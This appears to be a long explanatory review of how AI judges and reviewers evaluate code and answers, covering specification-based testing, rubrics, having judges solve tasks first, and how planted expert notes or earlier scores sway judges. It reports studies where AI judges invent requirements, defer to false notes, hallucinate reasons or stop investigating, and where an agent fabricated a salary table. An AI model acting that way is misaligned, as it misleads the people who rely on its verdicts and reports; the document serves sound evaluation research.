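Two people also read 636 of the summaries, 318 from each of two models. Of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48 preserved the bug, and half of these led to a misguided test, compared with 19 of the other 270. In 198 cases the summary described the correct behaviour, but the tests found the bug in 80 of those methods; a tester who knows what a method should do still has to find an input that exposes the bug.

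Keeping the code in the prompt also did harm when the models could revise their tests. The researchers returned the error messages from tests that had failed to run and asked for corrections three times. This added about 32 misguided tests and 18 bug-finding ones per model when the prompt contained the code, compared with 18 misguided and 36 bug-finding when it contained the summary. A team that lets a model keep repairing its tests with faulty code in the prompt may therefore end up with a larger test suite in which more tests treat the bug as correct.

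A tester seldom knows in advance whether the code is faulty, so the effect of the summaries on correct code matters. On correct code, 39% of tests raised a false alarm with the summary, slightly more than the 37% with the code. Both rates are high enough that someone needs to check a failing test before anyone changes the program.

### What a written specification adds

A specification is a statement of what a program should do that doesn't depend on its code, and deriving tests from one is called specification-based testing. A summary recovered from code is a substitute for a specification. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much a real specification helps. Models wrote small Python functions from a short request, or ticket, that left some cases unstated. This produced 48 programs across eight tasks, 30 of them faulty.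 Another model then wrote the same number of tests each time, one for each rule in the specification, except where noted in the table.

| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ticket | 0 |
| Ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to test invalid and extreme inputs | 18 |
| Ticket and specification as a paragraph | 27 |
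| Ticket and specification as a checklist, one test per rule | 30 |

One function, `clamp`, forces a number into a range between a lower and an upper limit. The specification says it should raise an error if the lower limit is above the upper one, but the programs didn't check for this. Testers who had only the ticket rarely thought to test this case, even when told to try invalid inputs. The checklist listed it, so the tester had to write a test for it.

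The specification also reduced false alarms. On three tasks with less obvious rules, testers with only the ticket and the instruction about invalid inputs rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for testers with the checklist. In one of these tasks, which converts a column number into a spreadsheet letter, all three sets of tests written from the ticket required an error for column 0, but the reference program returns an empty string. If a test is wrong in this way, the model repairing the program will change correct code to pass it.

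No tester in this study saw the code, because the researchers expected testers who read buggy code to assume the bug was intended. The study therefore measures the value of a specification and can't show how much hiding the code helps. Its main result also follows partly from the study's design, because the specification contained rules that the ticket left out, and nobody could have inferred all of them. Haeri and Ghelichi answer that the hidden tests used to judge the programs covered more than the listed rules, and that testers with the checklist still missed some bugs.

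Seeing the code might have helped the tester catch one of the missed bugs. The function splits a list into chunks, and the rule is that the chunk size must be at least 1. The tester tried a size of 0, which already caused an error, but missed that the program accepted −1. A tester who had read the program could have noticed which invalid sizes it accepted, and still used the rule to determine that they should cause an error. That would fit the difference Konstantinou and colleagues found between choosing inputs and predicting outputs.

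The specification also has to be complete. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs, the number of faulty programs caught fell from 30 to 6. When they added a wrong rule under which the buggy behavior was correct, the tests still caught all 30, because there was still a test for the correct rule. However, 15 of the 87 tests now checked for the wrong result.

The study also provides little evidence about algorithmic bugs, where the program follows the stated rules but gets a difficult calculation wrong. It included eight tasks of this kind, but the models made no mistakes in 45 valid programs, so it could not show whether the specification helps catch such bugs. The specification's advantage also disappeared on HumanEval+, a public set of well-specified programming problems.

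### Reading the tests before the code

Many reviewers read a patch along with the tests its author supplied, rather than writing their own. Some programmers recommend starting with the tests because they show what the patch is meant to do. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, tried this with 92 developers, who completed 154 reviews of two patches to a small game. The researchers had planted most of the faults, in both the program and its tests. A browser tool showed some reviewers the tests first, some the program first, and some only the program.

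Reviewers who saw the tests first found the same proportion of bugs in the program as those who saw the program first. They found more bugs in the tests, but fewer problems that would make the program hard to maintain, such as misleading names. Changing the order seems to have shifted their attention without making them better at catching bugs that affect users.

Reviewers could switch between the tests and the program whenever they liked, so the order was only a nudge. Even with a strict order, the author's tests are part of the work under review, so reading them first would not be a blind check. An author who misunderstood the task will probably have written the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the program. A reviewer is better protected against this if she derives the expected results herself.

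Showing reviewers the tests first may still be useful when nobody is reading them. In slides on how developers review code, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file on the list in more than half of reviews, and that they were almost half as likely to discuss test files as program files when a patch contained both. If a team relies on its tests to accept patches from an AI system, putting the tests first is an easy way to get someone to read them.

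### When AI reviewers reject correct code

An AI reviewer can fail in the opposite way from a misguided test, by finding faults that aren't there. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. The models had to judge whether each program met the requirement, and they couldn't run any code. In one version they answered only yes or no, in another they also explained the answer, and in a third they had to explain any rejection and repair the program.

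On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to explain and repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 26%, 34% and 36%. Under the longest prompt, all five models rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer faulty ones than under the shortest. These models are old, so the exact rates matter less than the direction of the change.

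The prompts asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation couldn't have led the models to reject a program. Apparently, being asked to explain and repair any program they rejected was enough to make them stricter. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for wrongly rejecting a program. In 48%, the model claimed a logical error, often without giving an input that would show it, and in 14% it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. A reviewer who decides what a program should do only after reading it can invent requirements as easily as copy them from the code.

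To correct wrong rejections, the researchers ran both the original program and the model's repair on the tests. If both pass and behave alike, the repair was unnecessary and the rejection changes to an acceptance. It also changes if the original passes and the repair fails. If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model judges again, up to twice. On HumanEval, this cut the average rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%, but most of the models accepted faulty programs slightly more often.

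Some of that improvement comes from the benchmark's own tests, which the filter ran along with others that GPT-4o wrote from the task. A reviewer with tests that good would have little need for a model's opinion, and weaker tests would let more faulty programs through the filter. But even outside this benchmark, a claimed fault is much more useful when it comes with an input on which the program fails.

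AI reviewers can also be too lenient. Favourable framing in a change's description lowers their detection of faults, and removing that framing restores it.

### Criteria from the repository

A reviewer can tailor her criteria to a project without basing them on the patch. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a model explores the repository as it stood before the change, reads the issue the patch should resolve, and writes a rubric. Its weighted criteria cover which files should change, whether the patch meets the request, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening existing tests, and how the program should behave when it runs. A second model sees the issue, the rubric and the finished patch, and scores the patch on these criteria.

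The researchers had two coding models write 16 patches for each of 500 real issues, then used several methods to choose one patch per issue. They ran the project's hidden tests to determine whether the chosen patch worked.

| Method of choosing | Issues resolved, Qwen3-32B | Issues resolved, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Judge reads the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
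| Tests written from the repository | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a model's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Rubric written from the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Best possible choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat the plain judge by about 4 points, but the plain judge never saw the repository, so the gain combines the effects of better information and of writing criteria in advance. Nobody tried a rubric whose writer had both explored the repository and read the patch, a comparison that would isolate the effect of not seeing the patch.

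The same model produced the tests, its own patch and the rubric from the repository without seeing the candidate patches, so these three are easier to compare with one another. The rubric did best. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that generated tests often fail to run or to separate good patches from bad ones, and that comparing candidates with the model's own patch penalises correct fixes written in a different style. A rubric can state what a fix must achieve without specifying how to write it.

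Rubrics can also be too strict. Human-written fixes scored above 0.8 out of 1 on average, but lost marks where the rubric was too specific about which lines should change. In a sample of 100 issues, a model reviewed the low scores that rubric criteria had given to patches that passed the hidden tests. It judged 54% of these low scores useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root of the problem or an unusual case, and 46% unhelpful. A low rubric score is therefore better used to prompt a closer look at a patch than to reject it outright.

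Choosing among patches for one issue is also easier than scoring one patch in isolation. A rubric that is too strict may lower the scores of all 16 patches without changing their order. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of rubric to compare scores across tasks and models, where uneven strictness would distort the result.

### An order of work for a reviewer

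No experiment has tested a complete review procedure, but these findings can be combined into one. It suits a human reviewer or a team that divides the steps among several models.

1. Read the original request before the author's account of the change. List the rules the patch must satisfy, including what should happen with invalid, empty and extreme inputs. Ask whoever made the request about cases it doesn't settle.
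2. If there is no usable request, have one person or model read the code, look for mistakes and describe the intended behaviour. Check that description against any other evidence of what users need, then give it to a tester who can't see the code.
3. Look at the repository as it stood before the change, and add the rules that any correct patch would have to respect there. Leave out guesses about where the edit should go.
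4. Write at least one test for each rule, save the tests with their expected values, and run them on the old version. If the patch is supposed to fix a bug, at least one test should fail there.
5. Run the tests on the patch, then read the patch and the author's tests. Use what they reveal to choose further inputs, but take each expected value from the rules.
6. Support a rejection with an input that fails or a rule that the patch breaks. If a rule changes along the way, keep the old version and write down why.

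One warning sign is a test whose expected value nobody can explain without pointing to the code. Another is a series of edits to failing tests until the patch passes. Some of those edits will be right, because testers make mistakes, but each needs a reason based on the request.

A team can also measure how often its tests copy faults from the code. Whenever someone fixes a bug that got through review, the team can rerun the old tests on the fixed version. A test that passed before the fix and fails after it probably copied the bug, unless the requirement has changed.

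To check whether good code is being wrongly rejected, the team can mix known correct patches into the ones under review. If the reviewer rejects many of them, or fixes that have worked for months keep scoring poorly on a rubric, the criteria are too strict or the reviewer is inventing requirements. The team should also include known faulty patches, since a reviewer who accepts everything would pass the first check.

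An incomplete list of rules is the hardest failure to notice, because every test passes and the review finds no problems. It shows up later as bugs in situations that no rule mentions. Writing more tests from the same list will help little, so the team will have to go back to the people who know how the program should behave.

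## Having an AI judge solve the task first

A tester can work out what a function should return without seeing its code. In the same way, an AI judge can solve a maths problem or an accounting question itself, then compare its result with the policy's answer. Designers of AI judges use three main procedures:

1. In *direct judging*, the judge receives the question and the policy's answer, and gives a verdict.
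2. In *solving in view*, the judge receives the same text, with an instruction to work out the problem before giving a verdict.
3. In *separate solving*, the judge first receives only the question and writes an answer, which the designer saves. A second step compares the saved answer with the policy's. A fresh call to the judge can do this, or an ordinary program if the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters.

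The judge's expected answer is blind only if the judge solves the task separately, without seeing the policy's answer. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on all the text in its context, including the prompt. A policy's answer in the prompt can therefore influence the judge's solution from the first word. Telling the judge to solve the problem "independently" changes what it writes first but doesn't remove the policy's answer from the context.

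### Early evidence from MT-Bench

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried all three procedures with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench is their set of 80 two-part questions for chat assistants. In one example, a man buys five books at $20 each, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One assistant answered $295. When GPT-4 judged this answer directly, it correctly listed the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the assistant right. Given only the question, GPT-4 answered $280.

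GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair twice with the order of the answers swapped. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments when it judged directly, 6 when it solved the question with the answers in view, and 3 when it had solved the question separately. In many cases, when GPT-4 solved the question with the answers in view, it made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was judging. Ten questions are too few to show that solving separately works better than solving with the answers in view, and GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer experiments have found much larger differences.

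### Newer tests of solving in view

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts. The model answered school maths problems, judged its answers directly, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Training made the wrong answers more convincing, so the share the model accepted rose from 72% to 94% while the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

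Zhou then tested other ways of judging these answers. When prompted to recompute the result and reject the answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it first solved the task separately, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

Another prompt left the policy's answer in view but made the judge write a line beginning "My answer:" before comparing. This also cut wrong acceptances to about 1%. So a judge that has already read an answer can sometimes still assess it correctly if it has to state a definite result of its own first. However, this test used only 128 problems, and the judge could solve about 93% of such problems. An answer in view might have more influence on problems where the judge is less sure. Having the judge solve the problem separately avoids this risk, because it works without seeing the policy's answer.

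The experiment also favours solving first in two ways. The policy had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so it made many mistakes that the same model wouldn't repeat when it could reason in writing. In a later part of the study, with a different policy, the direct judge could write up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while the separate solver could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on, so some of the gain there may come from extra thinking.

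Solving the task first can still work better than judging directly, even when the judge sees the candidate answers while solving. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of whether judges can pick the better of two answers, includes a widely used prompt, Arena-Hard, that asks the judge to write its own answer first. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, print a variant of this prompt that includes both candidate answers. They counted a judgment as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders. GPT-4o scored 47% with a short direct prompt and 62% with the Arena-Hard prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% and 60%. The longer prompt also tells the judge to correct mistakes and consider helpfulness, so solving may not explain the whole gain.

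In practice, AI judges rarely seem to solve the task separately. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation toolkits and found 24 for tasks where solving first would make sense. None required the judge to commit to an answer before comparing it with the policy's. Nine instructed the judge to work through the problem with the policy's answer in view, and all nine derive from a single prompt and repeat its typing error. A team using one of these nine could easily believe, mistakenly, that it has an independent check.

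### When the reference answer is wrong

The judge grades the policy against its own saved answer, so any mistake in that answer becomes a mistake in the check. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *No Free Labels*, using 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts graded 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then acted as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person.

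The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the experts about which of two answers was correct. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Had the judge answered the question correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
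| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A judge's own answer helped it on questions it could solve and hurt somewhat on questions it couldn't. A human reference answer helped on both kinds of question, and helped far more on those the judge couldn't solve.

The reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with experts averaged 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's expert-verified answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. The wrong references mostly led judges to mark correct answers as wrong. They did more harm than references taken from unrelated questions, probably because a judge can easily recognize that an unrelated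 reference is useless.

Published benchmarks also contain wrong references. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references that GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning. Writing a reference separately keeps the policy's mistakes out of it, but the judge can still make its own. Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least verify the references a model writes, which takes less work than writing them from scratch.

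Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges on 21 tasks to see whether models that can solve a question are also good at judging answers to it. They calculated the correlation between the two abilities, controlling for whether the answer being judged was right. When judges reasoned with that answer in view, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 judge-dataset pairs. Giving the judges their own saved answers raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average, and to above 0.5 in 22 of the pairs.

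The judging itself didn't necessarily improve by that much. A judge that compares everything with its own answer will do well where it solved the question and badly where it didn't. The stronger link mainly helps with choosing a judge, because a model's score on the task then predicts how well it will judge. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, saved answers beat ordinary reasoning only for judges that could solve more than about half the questions. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ elsewhere.

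### A worked example

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and a judge that solves 70% of such questions grades the policy's answers by solving the questions separately. Assume for now that the judge is equally likely to fail whether or not the policy is right. Then both are right on 560 questions, only the policy on 240, only the judge on 140, and neither on 60. Suppose they give the same wrong answer on a third of those 60, or 20 questions.

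If the judge rejects every answer that disagrees with its own, it accepts 580 answers, of which 560 are correct. About 97% of the accepted answers are therefore correct, compared with 80% of all answers before the check. But the judge also rejects 240 correct answers, more than half of its rejections. It gives the right verdict on 740 answers, fewer than the 800 it would get right by accepting every answer.

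The designer could instead send the 420 disagreements to a reviewer with more time or better tools. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the results change as follows.

| Outcome | Disagreement means rejection | Disagreement goes to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 560 | 776 |
| Correct answers rejected | 240 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 38 |
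| Wrong answers rejected | 180 | 162 |

Review removes nine-tenths of the false rejections but lets through 18 more wrong answers, because the reviewer sometimes agrees with the policy when the policy is wrong. The designer has to decide which error is worse. If a wrong answer could do serious harm and the policy can easily try again, automatic rejection may be better. But if the verdicts are used as training rewards, automatic rejection would penalise the policy for 30% of its correct answers.

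### Mistakes the judge and the policy share

The example assumes that the judge is no more likely to fail on questions the policy gets wrong than on the others. In practice, a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. Suppose both are wrong on 150 questions instead of 60, and give the same wrong answer on 100 of them. The overall scores are still 70% and 80%, but the judge now accepts 100 wrong answers, half of the policy's errors. A reviewer who sees only the disagreements won't catch any of them. The judge and the policy also agree on 750 questions instead of 580, so a designer could mistake the shared errors for a sign that the check is working.

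Zhou gives an upper limit on this kind of error. If the judge solves the task without being influenced by the policy's answer and accepts only exact matches, it accepts at most 1 − *s* of the wrong answers, where *s* is the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong. In the original example, *s* is 70%, so the judge could accept at most 30% of the wrong answers. With the shared errors, *s* falls to 25% and the limit rises to 75%. A designer therefore needs to measure the judge on questions the policy gets wrong, since its average score can be high even when *s* is low.

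Gozel's experiment gave a model many chances to find a judge's mistake. The model wrote 96 short programs over 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs in each round served as examples for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch, but many programs also merged ranges that do neither, such as 1–2 and 3–4. With a standard scoring prompt, the judge gave one of these programs full marks and praised the faulty line. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well while failing hidden tests. When the judge compared programs with a solution it had written in advance, no programs scored well while failing those tests.

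On another task, reading durations written as text, having the judge solve the task first increased the number of faulty programs that scored well from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so programs with the same fault looked correct. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, tried only four small tasks, and two were too easy to show a difference between the methods.

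Gozel also tried a simple check for this risk, having the judge solve the tasks beforehand and running its solutions on tests it hadn't seen. The judge failed the duration task in all three attempts. It solved the range task in only one of three, so its success there may have depended on which attempt it saved. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the range task every time, and as an ordinary judge it gave high marks to only 4 faulty programs. A model's general strength is therefore a poor guide to choosing a judge for a particular task.

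A judge that fails most of the tasks has little to gain from solving them first. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs. Committing to a solution first made the smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, slightly worse at telling working programs from faulty ones, but it helped a judge with 8 billion parameters.

Shared mistakes may also help to explain why judges favour stronger models. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges pairs of answers to maths problems. When only one answer was right, the judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% if that answer came from the model with the better overall record, but was often below 20% if it came from the weaker model. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more persuasively, and support this by predicting 70% to 75% of verdicts from features of style, such as sequences of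 nouns and verbs. But judges may well also fail on the problems that a strong model gets wrong, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

The judges were also worst at detecting when both answers were wrong. Stephan and colleagues got better results by having the judge solve the problem too and taking the majority of the three answers. This removes the influence of style, but the majority can still be wrong if two models make the same mistake. The judges were models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

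### When a judge ignores the reference

A correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions, by replacing correct references with wrong ones and having the judges grade answers against them. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer were Bing Russell. The judge marked the answer wrong based on its own knowledge that the enemy is Shere Khan.

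On science questions, replacing the references with random answers of the same type cut GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference from 98.5% to 49.8%. More plausible replacements cut it by 22 points. With random replacements, telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the drop from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

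Ignoring a reference that seems absurd can save a correct answer from a mistake in the answer key, but it's a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. The results from Krumdick and colleagues are more encouraging, because human references helped most on questions the judges had got wrong. Those references were true and included the full working, which may have made them easier to accept than a bare name that contradicts the judge's knowledge. Where answers have a fixed form, a program can avoid the problem by comparing them with the reference.

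### When solving first is a poor fit

Exact comparison works only when a question has one right answer or a program can recognise equivalent answers. A request for a travel itinerary has many good answers, and a judge that compares them with its own may mark down anything different. Two correct code patches can also look quite different. For such tasks, the judge can write criteria or tests in advance instead of a complete answer.

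Solving a task can also take far more work than checking an answer. The conference organiser from the opening section can confirm that a schedule has no conflicts much faster than she could draw one up, and drawing up her own would do little to help her judge whether another one works. Solving first makes more sense when checking an answer means redoing most of the work, as with a long calculation.

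The judge does less work per answer if it solves each question once and reuses its solution as a reference for grading many attempts, as Gozel's judge did. But a single wrong reference then affects the grade of every attempt at that question, so it is worth having a person verify the references that the designer plans to reuse most, starting with those that many of the policy's answers contradict. Contradictions won't reveal a reference that is wrong in the same way as the policy's answers, so the person should also check a random sample of the rest.

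## Withholding earlier verdicts and scores

Even a judge with a sound reference answer may read someone else's verdict before reaching its own, often because nobody thought to remove the earlier one. A cheap screening model may label a run "likely failure" so that a better judge looks at that run first, and the label stays in the record. A human reviewer may leave a note for colleagues in the same record. In a revision loop, where a policy resubmits its work until a judge accepts it, the software may copy the last round's score into the next judge's prompt.

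Labels, old scores and flattering change descriptions in code review are not part of the work, so deleting them leaves the judge with the same patch, files and transcript. Hiding code from a tester, by contrast, also hides clues that would help her aim her tests. Deleting a label or score loses only what the earlier reviewer knew, so the choice depends on what judges do with that knowledge.

### A score left over from the last round

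Kapetanovic and colleagues imitated a revision loop. Eight models, acting as judges, scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Another model had written the answers, which included summaries and code reviews, to be competent but not outstanding. Each judge saw every answer in three forms: alone, with a line describing it as a revision, and with that line plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the answer, but the judges couldn't know this. The researchers called each judge 100 times for each form of each answer at each of four randomness settings, attempting 192,000 evaluations in total.

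| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 points |

The changes are measured from the first form to the third. Only the last model's change in score could easily be due to chance. All eight models are older ones. Model size did not predict resistance, since the smallest Llama's score changed most.

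This may not be anchoring in the strict sense, where a lower number leads to a lower judgment. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 when it saw the piece alone, 4.80 when the prompt described it as a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about a quarter of a point. The judges may have been reacting partly to being told that the answer had failed before, so replacing the score with a vaguer "not accepted" might not help.

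A judge that believes an earlier score is genuine has some reason to use it. But in a real revision loop, that score was given to the previous draft, which the policy has since revised, so even a genuine score is poor evidence about the new draft.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns against content rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these labels when it judged the messages without seeing the old label, and 11% when its prompt included it. So a team that adds a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes may lose half the benefit by passing on the first label. The classifier had labelled another 219 messages correctly. When the researchers put a wrong label for these in the prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76% to 68%.

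Verdicts on other items can also affect a judge's decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of past cases separately, and found that the two move a model's decision on a new case in opposite directions. A judge working through a batch is safer with a fresh prompt for each item.

### A false note to a judge that can investigate

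A judge with tools should be harder to mislead, because it can check claims instead of trusting them. Brown and colleagues tested this with four judges that could run code, query databases, read files or search the web, depending on the task. The judges assessed about 980 finished agent runs from five datasets covering file organisation, databases, web research, terminal commands and software repairs. The researchers knew the true outcome of each run.

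Each judge first assessed a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed it three more times, with the only change being a note added to its instructions. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the run and determined with confidence that it had failed or succeeded, whichever contradicted the judge's majority verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy with the note |
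|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |

Brown and colleagues report that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which fits the total for Opus. The rate for individual pairs of judge and dataset ranges from 3% to 77%, though the highest figure comes from only 47 verdicts. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it, so a designer who chose a judge by its score on clean prompts would have chosen the one whose accuracy fell most. Sonnet's resistance to the note may be partly an artefact, because Sonnet produced the runs in two of the datasets, including the largest.

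Brown and colleagues had three models compare each harmful flip with the same judge's run without the note and sort the flip into one of three kinds.

*Over-trust* means that the judge found the right evidence but still sided with the note. In the database migration from the opening section, the judge confirmed that the work was correct but then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." In a subtler case, an agent identifying instruments in a museum's collection called one a huqin where the museum's title was erhu. The judge found both with and without the note that an erhu is a kind of huqin, but it treated the broader name as a minor inaccuracy without the note and as grounds for failure with it.

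*Hallucination* means that the judge invented a reason. One agent had sorted nine files into the right folders by size. The judge confirmed this, then decided that the agent must have been working in a backup copy, although the judge's own check had shown that the folder was the right one.

*Under-investigation* means the judge stopped too early. One task was to analyse a company database with about 240,000 current salaries, but the agent had made up a table of 12 salaries. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was finished, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never looked at the real tables, and rated the work 95% complete.

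Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet, while the other two judges' failures were more evenly spread. Three people independently labelled 97 of the flips. They also attributed most of them (73%) to over-trust, but they attributed only 9 to hallucination, compared with 26 in the models' labels.

This makes it less likely that telling the judge to look harder would help. For both Claude models, harmful flips were more common in assessments that took more steps (a correlation of just over 0.2), while for the other two judges they were less common. The researchers didn't control the number of steps, and ambiguous runs probably take longer to assess and are easier to flip, so the correlation doesn't show that investigating more causes harmful flips. But extra investigation didn't protect the stronger judges, which mostly had the right evidence already.

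### Wording, source and direction

To find out what makes a note influential, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed runs and a fixed list of error types, and asked which errors each run contained. They then added a note naming every type on the list and measured how many of the previously unmarked types Sonnet now marked. It marked 65% of these when the note stated that the errors were present, but 22% when the note stated that an expert had flagged the errors and that someone should verify them.

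The claimed source also mattered. The share was 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert, 62% when it named no source, and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found a similar ranking for labels on the answers themselves. Judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then those labelled as another person's, then those labelled as a model's. They almost never mentioned these labels in their explanations, so the explanations don't reliably show whether a label had any effect.

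Hedging a note reduced its effect but did not eliminate it. Changing "definitely" to "possibly" cut the share from 62% to 22%. In the main experiment, a note in which a reviewer said they had only skimmed the run but thought it might be incomplete overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

On four of the five datasets, notes that a run had failed did more harm than notes that it had succeeded. The exception was software repair, where the agent's own passing tests may have made a false note of success easier to believe. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, found a stronger asymmetry when six small models judged whether content was unsafe. When simulated colleagues disagreed with them, the models gave in about 75% of the time if the colleagues called the content unsafe and about 17% of the time if they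 called it safe.

Hu and Qu's main result is that a panel can't be relied on to cancel out such errors. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but a shared note pushes them all towards the same one. When the simulated colleagues abstained, the six models wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items on average, and a majority vote lowered this to 43%. When all six read the same wrong opinion, the average rose to 87.5% and the vote flagged every harmless item.

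### What an instruction saves

Brown and colleagues tried four ways to keep the expert's note from influencing Sonnet's verdicts. The first was a single instruction telling Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable or adversarial, and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The second required Sonnet to cite an observed artefact for every requirement. The third was a page of advice they distilled from Sonnet's past mistakes. The fourth was a second pass that overturned any failing verdict that didn't cite a specific observed fault.

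Their flip rates give a rough estimate of the net effect. If a judge starts with accuracy *a*, and the harmful and helpful flip rates are *f* and *h*, its new accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*. The last two columns show the result for judges that start at 60% and 80%, assuming both have Sonnet's flip rates.

| What the judge receives | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Starts at 60% | Starts at 80% |
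|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Note | 18% | 30% | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Note and instruction | 5% | 12% | 61.8% | 78.4% |
| Note and required citations | 16% | 19% | 58.0% | 71.0% |
| Note and page of advice | 8% | 13% | 60.4% | 76.2% |
| Note and second pass | 16% | 29% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Removing the note works best for the better judge, and the instruction recovers most of the loss, but the designer's choice hardly matters for the weaker judge. These totals depend heavily on the flip rates. With the 11% and 33% that Sonnet showed across all the runs, the unprotected note would bring the two judges' totals to about 67% and 78%.

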